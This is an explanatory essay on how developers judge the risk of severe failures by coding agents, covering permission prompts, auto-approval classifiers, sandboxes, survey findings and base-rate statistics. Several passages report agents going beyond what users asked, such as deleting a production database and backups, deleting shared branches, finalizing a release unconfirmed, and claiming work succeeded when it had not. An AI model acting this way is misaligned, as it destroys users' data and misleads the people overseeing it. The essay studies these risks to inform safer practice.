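# Personal experience and base rates in developers' beliefs about AI agent failures

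## Coding agents, severe failures and base rates

A coding agent is a program in which a language model does software work by choosing actions, such as editing a file, running a shell command or querying a database, and carrying them out through tools. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, and Cursor. Their use has spread quickly. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey by the programmers' site Stack Overflow in which 31% of developers reported using agents, and a smaller follow-up in April 2026 in which 59% did.

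Coding agents can run commands as well as suggest code, so their mistakes can reach live systems. According to the founder of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental firms, an agent deleted the company's production database and its backups in a single request to the cloud provider (Computing, *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*). The provider later recovered the data. Anyone who lets an agent run commands on important systems is relying on a guess about how often such failures happen, usually without having seen one.

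### What happens in a session

A session is one continuous piece of work by an agent for a user. It starts with a request, such as to fix some failing tests. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists what the agent might then do: run the tests, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. Each step is a tool call. The program executes the call and returns the result to the model, which uses it to choose the next step. This repeats until the task is done or the user intervenes.

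Coding agents often run shell commands as well as editing code. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs, and more than 45% of the agents' tool calls were shell commands. A shell command can do whatever the developer could do from the same terminal. If the agent can access the developer's login for a live database, that includes changing or deleting the database.

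The user's most direct control is the permission prompt, which requests approval before the agent acts. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code's Manual mode lets the agent read files freely but requires approval for most edits, shell commands and network requests. Users who tire of the prompts can write allow rules, which let named commands run without one. Ask rules force a prompt, and deny rules block a command outright. An allow rule can permit far more than it appears to. For example, a rule that allows every Python command lets the agent do nearly anything, because it can do so through a Python script.

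Auto-approval is a setting that lets the agent act without asking the user each time. Claude Code offers several modes of it. One approves file edits and common file commands, including deletions, inside the project folder. Another approves almost everything, and Anthropic recommends it only for isolated machines. Auto mode is less permissive than the second but more permissive than the first. It uses a second model, the classifier, to review actions and block those it rates as risky. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that file reads and edits inside the project skip the classifier, while shell commands generally go to it unless a narrow allow rule already covers them. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user.

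Developers used to have to switch on auto mode themselves. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on most individual and team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August, and noted that users had been approving 97% of prompts anyway. Newer versions start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode on any plan, so a developer who never changes the settings now sees few prompts. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

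A sandbox limits what an action can reach once it runs, whoever approved it. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes Codex's sandbox, which determines what the agent can technically do, from its approval policy, which determines when the agent must ask. By default, Codex on a developer's own machine can write only to the current workspace and has no network access, so a sandboxed command cannot delete a remote database. This protection ends if the agent asks to leave the sandbox and a person or a second agent approves. OpenAI says the second agent weighs the user's intent and the action's likely impact.

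Users can also interrupt an agent. In Claude Code, pressing Escape cancels the running tool call, but this helps only if somebody is watching. In the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, the median turn took about 20 seconds, but one in a thousand ran for 55 minutes or more, and few people watch a terminal for that long.

Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, so the user can undo damaging edits. Anthropic points out that these snapshots do not cover databases, outside services or deployments. Recovering those depends on having a backup that the agent could not reach.

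### Severe failures and ordinary errors

A severe failure is an agent action that the user did not ask for and that causes serious harm which is hard or impossible to undo. The definition combines severity, reversibility and authorization, which can vary independently. Overwriting a scratch file without permission is not a severe failure, because the harm is trivial. Dropping a customer database on a clear instruction is disastrous, but it doesn't count either, because the user asked for it.

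Whether a command can be undone depends more on the environment it runs in than on the command itself. A deletion that takes an afternoon to repair from a tested backup might ruin a company that has none.

Authorization is the least clear of the three. In one case from Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehavior, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of the code), and it deleted branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the local copies. In another, a user asked the agent to cancel a job, and it tried to delete the job with the closest-matching name. Anthropic distinguishes overeager behavior, where the agent has the right goal but goes beyond what the user would approve, from honest mistakes, where it treats a shared resource as a test one. Either can produce a severe failure, because the user didn't ask for the harm in either case.

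For a study of real sessions in May and June 2026, Anthropic turned these ideas into two scales from 0 to 10. The first measures harm, with 0 for a fully reversible local action, 7 for something like deleting rows from a production database, and 10 for irreversible damage to a whole company. The second measures how explicitly the user had asked for the action. This is a workable version of the definition, but the first scale combines severity and reversibility, so a large harm with a good backup could get the same score as a smaller permanent one.

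Ordinary errors, by contrast, are common. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined logs of 20,574 sessions and used a language model to find every episode in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. They found 16,118 episodes, or roughly four for every five sessions. In 90.5% of them, the only harm was wasted effort or lost trust, because the agent had ignored an instruction, misread a request, or said that something worked when it did not. In another 8.44%, the agent did damage that was easy to reverse, such as breaking a build.

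Eleven episodes (0.07%) did damage that was hard to reverse. In one, the agent rewrote a project's history and deleted work that the developer had not yet saved to it. In another, it finalized a release without confirmation. Not all eleven would count as severe in the sense above. The count is also rough, because it leaves out whatever the developers fixed silently or never noticed, and because the model's severity labels matched those of human experts only 64% of the time. Still, the eleven episodes occurred in at most eleven of the 1,639 code repositories that the logs came from, so the researchers found no such episode in over 99% of them.

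### Base rates, exposure and reference classes

A base rate is a number of failures divided by the exposure in which they could have happened:

base rate = failures ÷ exposure

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by exposure, the amount of use in which those failures occurred. News reports generally give only the number of failures. Ten deleted databases would be alarming if agents had run a thousand sessions, but much less so if they had run a billion.

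A failure rate can look very different depending on the unit chosen. Suppose 100 developers at a company use a coding agent for a year. Each runs 1,000 sessions, about four per working day, and each session involves 100 tool calls. Ten severe failures occur over the year.

| Unit of exposure | Amount in the year | Rate for the same ten failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool call | 10,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
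| Session | 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Developer-year | 100 | 1 in 10 |

The company is hypothetical, but its proportions are realistic. The sessions in *SWE-chat* average about 110 tool calls, and *Codified Context* (2026) records 283 sessions in 70 days of work on one codebase, which is also about four a day. One failure in a million tool calls sounds negligible and one in ten developer-years sounds alarming, yet both rates describe the same year. The rate per tool call is useful to an engineer designing a filter for individual commands, but an employer setting a budget will want the rate per developer-year.

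Products define a "session" differently, so a rate per session from one product can't be applied to another without conversion. *AgentLogs* (2026), a collection of 635,886 sessions of cloud agents on GitHub, treats each execution of the agent as one session. These sessions average about 45 tool calls, less than half the *SWE-chat* figure. In Claude Code, a developer who resumes yesterday's conversation continues the same session.

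Vendors' own figures have the same problem. Cursor reports that its classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats in its Auto-review mode interrupt the user at least once. The 4% excludes most actions, which never reach the classifier.

A base rate also depends on the reference class, the set of comparable cases from which it is taken. Suppose that the agent could reach a live database in 10,000 of the invented company's 100,000 sessions, and that nine of the ten failures happened in those sessions. Such access is a hazard, a feature of the environment that makes severe harm possible. The failure rate is 9 in 10,000 in sessions with live access and 1 in 90,000 in the rest, about eighty times lower. A developer who always works with live access and runs 1,000 sessions a year has a nearly 60% chance of at least one severe failure in that year. A colleague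 who runs as many sessions but never has live access has about a 1% chance. The company-wide rate of 1 in 10,000 is correct, but it is not a good estimate of either developer's risk.

Readers can easily apply a published rate to the wrong class of sessions. Anthropic's 2026 study compared only sessions that the company's safety pipeline had already flagged for review. Among these, it found a harmful action at production level that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Someone who took the 2.4% as a rate for all sessions would expect a developer with 1,000 sessions a year to have about 24 of these events.

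### From a rate to a decision

Frequency alone does not settle what a developer should do. Suppose a severe failure costs $200,000 and happens once in 10,000 sessions. The expected loss is the one multiplied by the other:

$200,000 × 1/10,000 = $20 per session

If the agent also makes a mistake in every second session that takes $10 worth of the developer's time to fix, those mistakes cost $5 per session on average. That is a quarter of the average cost of the severe failure, even though the developer complains about the small mistakes every day and most developers will never see the severe one.

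The $20 gives a rough ceiling on what prevention is worth. A precaution that removes the risk entirely and costs less than that per session pays for itself; one that costs more does not. And the ceiling moves with the rate. For the developer with live database access in the invented company, the expected loss is $180 a session, which would justify a good deal of inconvenience. For the colleague without it, the figure is about $2, and reading every prompt with care may well be a waste of time. (An average also flatters the risk for anyone who could not survive the loss. A firm with $50,000 in the bank does not pay $20 a session; it pays nothing for a long while and then closes.)

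So it matters whether a developer's belief about the rate is roughly right or wrong by a factor of ten. Yet of the 100 developers in the example, at least 90 finish the year without a severe failure, and the rest have seen one or a few. How do developers form a belief about a rate that almost none of them can observe?

Developers' most direct source of information about agent failures is their own use, which amounts to hundreds of sessions a year for a regular user. This experience seems to shape behavior. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an Anthropic study found that new users of Claude Code let about 20% of sessions run on full auto-approval and that experienced users grant it more autonomy, although improvements in the product probably contribute to the difference too. Developers also hear about their colleagues'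 experiences. News of public incidents spreads much further, through social media and the technology press. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 73% of the developers who answered the relevant question knew of at least one security or privacy incident or concerning practice involving agents. Vendors also publish figures drawn from far more sessions than any one developer will run.

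## What developers say about agent risk and what they approve

Most developers who answer surveys say they worry about what agents might do, and most also approve some agent actions without looking closely. These findings are compatible because the surveys measure different things. Concern is how much a risk bothers someone. A probability estimate is how often someone expects a failure, such as the number of sessions in 10,000 that will end with a deleted database. Behavior is what the developer does, such as reading a permission prompt or clicking through it.

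Developers who are equally concerned about a failure may disagree about how likely it is. For example, two developers might both say they are very concerned about unsafe commands, and each might stand to lose $200,000 in a severe failure. Ana thinks this happens once in 1,000 sessions, and Ben thinks it happens once in a million. Ana's expected loss is $200 a session, or two hours of her time at $100 an hour. Ben's is 20 cents, or about seven seconds at the same rate. If both skim their approval prompts, Ana is being careless by her own estimate, but Ben is not. Their answers would look the same in a survey that recorded their concern and their skimming but not their estimates.

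### A survey of 203 agent users

The best evidence on concern and approval in the same people comes from Wu and colleagues, who surveyed current users of coding agents in August and September 2026. They recruited first through social media posts and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn, and then through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies, to reach developers outside North America. They kept 203 of 583 submissions, 124 from social media and referrals and 79 from Prolific. Most of the rejected submissions had been completed in under 13 minutes, while pilot testers took about 24. Others failed attention checks or were duplicates, and five came from respondents that identified themselves as bots.

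The respondents had used agents for a median of 12 months, and half used them daily. About 38% worked on production systems. The sample doesn't represent developers in general, and it leaves out anyone who has stopped using agents. The answers are self-reports about the past month, so they depend on memory and on what people are willing to admit.

Most respondents were very or extremely concerned about every risk on the list: 68% about agents leaking personal data, 68% about agents leaking secrets such as passwords, 64% about excessive permissions, 64% about insecure code and 62% about unsafe commands. These numbers are so close that they may reflect general unease about agents more than five separate judgments.

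Wu and colleagues then asked how often respondents approved seven types of action without close review. Sixty-four percent often did so for at least one type. The shares for individual types ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside tools. The researchers treat approval without close review as a habit rather than a mistake, because approving a familiar, low-risk action at a glance can be reasonable.

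The survey didn't ask about allow rules. A developer who has allowed all the routine commands is prompted only for unusual ones, while a developer with no such rules is prompted for everything, so "often" can mean very different things. Also, 79% of the sample used Claude Code, so some respondents may have seen few prompts after auto mode became its default in August.

Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Developers can review finished code at leisure and return to it later, while a permission prompt appears in the middle of a task and requires them to predict what a command will do. However, developers who inspected diffs, which are line-by-line listings of changes, were less likely to approve destructive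 commands without a close look.

Requiring approval or a warning before risky actions was the most common safeguard, at 63%. It also loses the most effectiveness when people stop reading the prompts. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy didn't compensate with other safeguards. Wu and colleagues tested 110 pairings of a development activity with a safeguard and found no significant link in any.

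Only 20% of respondents logged or audited what their agents did. This affects safety and also what developers believe about risk. Without a record, a developer who approves a dangerous command that happens to do no harm may never learn of the near miss, and will remember the session as uneventful.

### Why do people who know of incidents approve more?

In this survey, developers who had heard about agent incidents reported reading their prompts less carefully than those who had not. Of the 147 respondents who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or concerning practice, 103 (70%) said they often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 20 (43%) of the 46 who reported none.

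Wu and colleagues express the gap as an odds ratio. The odds of approving without close review were 103 to 44 (about 2.3) in the aware group and 20 to 26 (about 0.8) in the other group, a ratio of roughly 3 (3.02 by their exact method). Aware developers were about 1.6 times as likely, not three times as likely, to approve without close review (70% versus 43%).

After adjustment for how often and how long people had used agents, and for how they were recruited, the odds ratio was 2.76 (95% confidence interval 1.32 to 5.78). If 43% of unaware developers often approve without close review, that ratio implies that about 68% of aware developers do, with an interval from about 50% to 82%. The gap could therefore be as small as about 7 percentage points or as large as about 39. The comparison group has only 46 people, and among the social media recruits alone, some estimates were too uncertain to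 rule out no effect.

The "aware" group may also include developers who have never heard of an agent deleting anything, because code with a password written into it counted as a concerning practice.

Heavy use of agents could produce the whole pattern even if the stories had no effect. People who use agents all day probably hear more stories, and they also face more prompts, which makes skimming more tempting. Adjusting for use only moved the ratio from 3.02 to 2.76, so differences in use seem to explain little of the gap. But the measures of use are coarse. One daily user might run two sessions a day and another twenty, and the adjustment doesn't include the number of prompts each saw.

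The adjustment can't account for differences in what an agent could damage. A developer who reads about a deleted database might move the agent to a disposable machine with no access to live data, and then stop reading prompts. That is sensible, but the survey would record someone who knows about incidents and approves without looking. Two other results make this less convincing as a general explanation. The 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems reported more approval without close review than the others for six of the seven types of action, and more concerned developers were no more likely to use safeguards. Neither result is conclusive, because people can build safety-critical software on an isolated machine, and being concerned is not the same as knowing about incidents.

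Knowing about incidents could also reassure developers. Someone who has heard about five serious failures but has used the same tools every day without trouble may conclude that such failures happen to other people. The adjustment for length of use captures this effect only indirectly, if at all. To test it, researchers would need to ask respondents whether they had experienced a failure themselves and how likely they thought one was.

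The causation could also run the other way. Developers who approve freely may see more go wrong, and become aware of incidents by experiencing them. A survey taken at a single point in time can't distinguish this from the other explanations.

Wu and colleagues suggest another possibility, that developers stop checking individual prompts and watch the agent's progress instead. Of the developers asked, 57% said they watched the output and intervened when needed, and in Claude Code usage logs, experienced users both auto-approve and interrupt more often. Watching works well when an agent goes wrong gradually, but it is much less useful when a single command can delete a database before anyone can interrupt it.

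Because so many explanations remain possible, the survey gives little reason to believe that incident stories make developers careless. It does count against the idea that the stories make developers much more careful, because some other difference between the groups would then have to be large enough to outweigh that effect.

### How developers of agent products rank risks

Interviews show more of the reasoning behind these judgments. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers from different product teams. They build agents for others to use, so they are not quite the same population as the users of coding agents. Each participant rated how relevant various risks were to their own product, ranked five of the relevant ones, and explained the ranking.

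Nine participants described agents as too new for their organizations to have established practices or expertise. One said there were "zero resources available", and another said hardly any senior colleagues had built agents. So they relied on their own judgment and their experience with earlier AI systems that were not agents. That experience can mislead them, because the kind of mistake that produces a false sentence in a chatbot's reply can become a command when an agent has access to a terminal. One participant's agent drew the cybersecurity team's attention for "trying to find and delete root folder".

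Participants mostly ranked risks by their effect on the product. Fourteen prioritized risks that would make the agent worse at its task, 13 risks that would put off users, 12 failures in production and 11 legal trouble. A deleted customer database would be serious by all four criteria, so ranking by product success doesn't necessarily place severe failures low on the list. But the criteria all concern consequences, and a risk with terrible consequences can still be too unlikely to deserve much work.

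When participants considered how likely a risk was, they relied mainly on their confidence in the technology. Fourteen worried less about a risk when they trusted the model, the tools or the design of the system. One was relaxed about agents inventing tool calls, partly because of the team's technique, and said its agents "don't hallucinate anymore, especially with the larger models."

This is probably partly right, since better models make fewer of the mistakes that people used to see every day. But a developer who used to see an invented tool call every day and hasn't seen one for a month has learned only that the rate has fallen a lot. It could now be one in a thousand or one in a million, and the difference matters a great deal if the mistake could destroy a database.

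Not all participants were confident. One gave leaks of proprietary data a high priority because nobody fully understood how to prevent them. Ten struggled to assess risks at all, for reasons such as having no reliable examples of correct behavior to test against. All 35 worked at the same company and had already dealt with agent risks in some way, so they were probably more alert to these risks than most developers.

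### What larger surveys add

The largest surveys ask about trust. In 2025, Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reported that use of AI tools was rising while trust in them was falling. The next year's results look far more positive. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) gives these answers from 14,304 people who were asked how much they trusted the output of AI tools or agents at work:

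| Answer | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Trust it when the output is easy to verify | 48% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16% |
| Do not trust it for most tasks | 12% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 7% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI | 1% |

Stack Overflow adds up the four answers that express some trust and compares the total, 87%, with 31% in 2025. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the answer options changed between the two years and the 87% includes people who trust AI only with low-risk tasks. The 48% is also hard to apply to severe failures, because a developer can verify a function by running its tests but has to work out what a deletion command will delete before running it.

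Concern seems to have fallen as use has grown. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), based on 1,100 responses from late April, found that 44% strongly agreed that security was a concern with using agents, down from 56% in the 2025 survey. The share who strongly agreed that accuracy was a concern fell from 57% to 47%. Perhaps developers relaxed as they gained experience, or perhaps those who had recently started using agents were already less worried. The two surveys may also have drawn different kinds of respondents. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that people choose to take part in Stack Overflow's annual surveys, and that regular visitors to the site are more likely to see them.

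Frequent users tend to be happier with AI. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 62% of all respondents and 71% of daily users view AI favorably. In Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), 47% of weekly users named lack of trust as a barrier to learning with AI, compared with 38% of daily users. These differences could arise because good experiences build trust or because people who trust AI choose to use it more.

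Developers appear more cautious in the April survey than in Wu and colleagues' later one. In April, 60% said they blocked agents from making unapproved changes to systems, and 63% said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot. The answers can all be true, since someone who insists on approving every change but approves most of them without reading would look careful in the April survey and careless in the later one. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners across many industries and found that 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. That figure indicates how often people get a chance to check an agent's work, but not how well they check it.

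Only 20% of respondents in the 2026 annual survey used AI to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems, but other respondents' agents could also damage a production system if they had access to it.

In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 448 Microsoft developers about where they wanted AI to play a role over the next one to three years, and what they did not want it to handle. Most were happy for AI to produce work under their oversight. Developers with more AI experience or more tolerance for risk accepted more autonomy for AI, and developers were less willing to let AI act on tasks they felt accountable for.

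Developers may not follow these preferences in practice. When Wu and colleagues asked how much autonomy developers actually gave their agents, the type of activity explained only about 2% of the variation, while differences between developers explained 28%. Most of the rest was unexplained. Wu and colleagues suggest that habit and convenience may matter more than the stakes of each task, and that tools encourage this by setting permissions for a whole session or project.

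Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don’t Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 experienced developers at work and surveyed 99 more. They concluded that professionals keep control by planning the work and checking the output. They sought out people likely to be having some success with AI, so their findings may be more positive than is typical. The later survey raises the possibility that developers control the code much better than the commands.

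### The missing probability estimates

None of these studies reports a developer's numerical estimate of how often an agent will cause a severe failure, and no published survey appears to have asked for one. Wu and colleagues report ratings of concern and of how often people behave in certain ways. Lee and colleagues used relevance ratings and rankings. Huang and colleagues asked how often developers had to modify an agent's code and how much they enjoyed the work. In the IBM interviews, the closest figure was one developer's view that an agent does more harm than good once its performance falls below 80%, but this is a standard for ordinary tasks.

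Nobody can yet say whether developers generally underestimate the risk of severe failure, because the surveys didn't measure their beliefs about that risk. Some developers surely underestimate it, and others may overestimate it.

Researchers do ask other people for such numbers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected judgments from 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk, including the probability of a catastrophic outcome. Those are risks to society at large, and their probabilities are harder to estimate than the chance that an agent deletes something on a particular developer's system.

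The question would need careful wording because the answer depends on the unit of exposure, as *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) also points out. One developer might answer "How likely is your agent to destroy important data?" with 0.01%, thinking of the next session. Another might answer 10%, thinking of the next 1,000 sessions, even though both have almost the same per-session rate in mind.

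A better question would specify the event, the exposure and the setting: "In 10,000 sessions like the ones you ran last month, how many times would the agent, without being asked, destroy data that you could not restore within a day?" Researchers could ask this of the same people whose approvals they study, preferably measuring those approvals with logs or tests that include dangerous prompts instead of relying on memory. They could then separate developers who skim approval prompts because they think the risk is tiny from those who think it is substantial and skim anyway. Better incident data might persuade the first group, but the second would need prompts that are easier to judge, or agents that can't reach the live database.

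## What a clean personal record can show

Suppose a developer has run 1,000 sessions with a coding agent, about a year's work at four a day, and has never had a severe failure. The developer can work out which failure rates would make a year without one surprising. Zero failures divided by 1,000 sessions is zero, but the true rate can't be assumed to be zero because the agent could still delete something important tomorrow.

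### The rule of three

Let p be the probability of a severe failure in any one session, and n the number of sessions. If p is the same in every session and the sessions don't affect one another, the probability of getting through all n without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians look for the value of p at which this falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

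p ≈ 3/n

For a developer who has run 1,000 sessions without a severe failure, the upper limit on the true failure rate is 0.3% a session, or about one in 333. If the true rate were any higher, fewer than one developer in 20 would get through 1,000 sessions without a severe failure. The true rate could be far below this limit. The probability that it is under 0.3% is not necessarily 95%, because that probability depends on what the developer had reason to believe beforehand.

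Doctors call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not yet had a disaster with a particular operation. The rule came from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, "If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?"

The same formula gives the chance of a clean record at other failure rates:

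| True rate per session | Chance of 1,000 sessions without a severe failure |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% |
| 1 in 333 | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% |

A record of 1,000 clean sessions is strong evidence against a failure rate of one in 100, but it barely distinguishes one in 10,000 from one in a million. It would partly settle the disagreement between Ana, who puts the rate at one in 1,000, and Ben, who puts it at one in a million. Someone who thought one of them was right, and started with even odds, should now favor Ben by 73% to 27%.

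If one session in 10,000 has a severe failure, 100,000 developers who each run 1,000 sessions a year would have about 10,000 severe failures between them in a year. Roughly 9,500 of the developers would have at least one, and the other 90,500 could honestly report a year without any. To bring the upper limit on the failure rate down to one in 10,000, a single developer would need 30,000 clean sessions, which would take 30 years.

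Makers of driverless cars have the same problem on a larger scale. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far the cars would have to drive to show they were as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the formula above, driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

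Even that assumes that nobody dies during the test. To measure a death rate of about this size to within 20%, the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough evidence that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do. In the same way, a developer who uses a coding agent for a year can learn a lot about how often it breaks a build but very little about how often it would destroy a database.

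### Combining a record with a population rate

The rule of three uses only the developer's own sessions. If the developer also knows that severe failures happen once in 10,000 sessions across all users, the beta-binomial model can combine that rate with the developer's own record.

The binomial part gives the probability of x failures in n sessions for a developer whose failure probability is p. The beta part describes how p varies from one developer to another. It is a distribution over the values from 0 to 1, written Beta(a, b), where a and b are positive numbers. Its mean is a/(a + b), and for a given mean, a larger a + b makes developers more alike. This is the prior, the belief before seeing the developer's record. After x failures in n sessions, Bayes' theorem changes it to Beta(a + x, b + n − x), the posterior, which has this mean:

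(a + x) / (a + b + n)

The prior therefore works like an earlier record of a failures in a + b sessions, to which the developer adds the new one. For a clean record, x is zero. Three priors give very different results:

| Prior | Mean rate before | Mean rate after 1,000 clean sessions | Chance of a severe failure in the next 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beta(1, 1) | 1 in 2 | 1 in 1,002 | 50% |
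| Beta(1, 9999) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 11,000 | 8% |
| Beta(0.1, 999.9) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 4% |

The flat prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every value of p as equally likely, so it gives an even chance that the agent causes a severe failure in more than half of all sessions, which nobody believes. Beta(0.5, 0.5), another supposedly neutral prior, leads to a mean of one in 2,002, about half the mean from the flat prior. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that such priors can conflict and that deliberately cautious estimates can lead to bad decisions later. If a severe failure costs $200,000, a developer who used the 0.3% upper limit as an estimate would expect to lose $600 a session. With the Beta(1, 9999) prior, the expected loss is about $18. A developer who budgeted for $600 might give up using agents for no good reason.

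The other two priors have the same mean but assume different amounts of variation between developers. Beta(1, 9999) is equivalent to 10,000 sessions of prior data, so 1,000 clean sessions hardly change the estimate. Under Beta(0.1, 999.9), about half of developers have a failure rate below one in a million, while about 2.4% have a rate above one in 1,000 and account for roughly 41% of all failures. Under this prior, 1,000 clean sessions are decent evidence that a developer is not in that 2.4%, and the estimate halves.

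A developer can therefore learn more from personal experience, good or bad, when risk varies widely between setups. For example, one failure in 1,000 sessions would raise the estimate to about one in 5,500 under Beta(1, 9999), and to about one in 1,800 under Beta(0.1, 999.9).

Such variation might come from differences in what agents can access. Suppose that ten of the invented company's 100 developers always work with access to the live database and the other 90 never do. A developer who didn't know which group they were in would start with an estimated failure rate of one in 10,000. After 1,000 clean sessions, the estimate would be about one in 20,000, as in the last row of the table. But the developer could also find out which group they were in by spending five minutes checking whether the agent can use the database login. The two groups' failure rates differ by a factor of about eighty.

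Developers still have good reason to take their own records seriously. A personal record reflects the developer's own codebase, tools and habits, while a population rate averages over people who run agents on disposable machines and people who give them production credentials. Software also behaves differently for different users. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, called it a truism that an operating system's reliability differs greatly from one site to another. And when little is at stake, a clean record may be all a developer needs. If the worst the agent could do is destroy a day's work worth $800, even a 0.3% failure rate means an expected loss of only $2.40 a session.

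For severe failures, a clean record usually needs support from other evidence. Littlewood and Strigini were concerned with software whose failure could kill people, such as aircraft controls that must have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They showed that an observer with no prior beliefs who has watched a program run for some time without failing should give even odds that it will run for as long again. After 1,000 clean hours, that means a 50% chance of another 1,000. (A developer who uses Claude Code for 20 hours a week, the average that Anthropic reports, gets through about 1,000 hours in a year.)

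They also considered an observer who wants to conclude, after 1,000 clean hours, that a program has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing. In one of their examples, the observer must already have put that chance at 46% before the test, so the clean hours added only four percentage points.

The driverless car figures also depend on prior confidence. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) reworked the RAND calculation in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. The required 275 million miles fell to 69 million for an assessor who was already 90% confident that the cars were a hundred times safer than human drivers, and rose to 476 million for one who was only 10% confident of this. The researchers suggest that high confidence could come from a simple backup system that engineers can verify separately, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. For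 a coding agent, the closest equivalents are a sandbox, read-only database access, and backups that the agent can't touch. A developer who has these can reasonably believe that the risk is far below 0.3%, mostly because of the safeguards and only slightly because of the quiet year.

### When the sessions are not comparable

O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, lists the rule of three's assumptions as independent events, two possible outcomes and a constant probability. A developer who uses the rule also assumes they would have noticed a failure. None of these assumptions quite holds for coding agents, so a clean record often shows less than the rule implies.

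Sessions are not independent, because those on the same project share code, credentials and settings. Suppose the 1,000 sessions were split evenly across 20 projects, and each project either had a dangerous flaw that 50 sessions would certainly expose, or had none. The developer would then have run only 20 separate trials. Solving (1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05 gives an upper limit of 14% for the share of projects with the flaw, which is high for someone about to start a new project. Real projects are less extreme, but software failures do tend to cluster. The reasons Salako and Zhao (2022) give in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* include that a run of similar inputs can all trigger the same fault, and that one failure can corrupt a program's internal state and make the next more likely. They found that assuming independence can make reliability claims too optimistic,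 though in some cases it does no harm.

The agent also changes. A developer's 1,000 sessions might cover several models and dozens of versions of the program around them, and some changes are hard for users to see. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reported that three changes in March and April 2026 made Claude Code worse at coding for some users, although the model weights stayed the same. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reported that one of these changes lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium. Anthropic wrote that it had trouble at first telling the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and that its own tests didn't initially reproduce the problems. The complaints were about quality, and there is no evidence that severe failures became more common. But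 if Anthropic couldn't easily tell that its product had become worse at everyday work, a single user is very unlikely to notice a change in the rate of a failure that happens once in 10,000 sessions.

Developers also change their own setups, often by giving the agent more autonomy as they gain experience. A developer who read every prompt for the first 500 sessions and none for the next 500 has only 500 sessions of evidence about working without reading them.

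Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much damage a bad software fix can do, so a long clean record before the fix guarantees nothing after it. But discarding the record would be wasteful if there are good reasons to think the new version is at least as safe. Zhao and colleagues worked out a compromise for a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death, which in their example is just enough to show that it is as safe as a human driver. If the assessor is 99% confident that a new version is no worse, it needs about 19 million more miles without a death. At 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million. That is more than the original car needed, because the assessor has strong independent grounds for trusting the old version but trusts the new one only by comparison with it.

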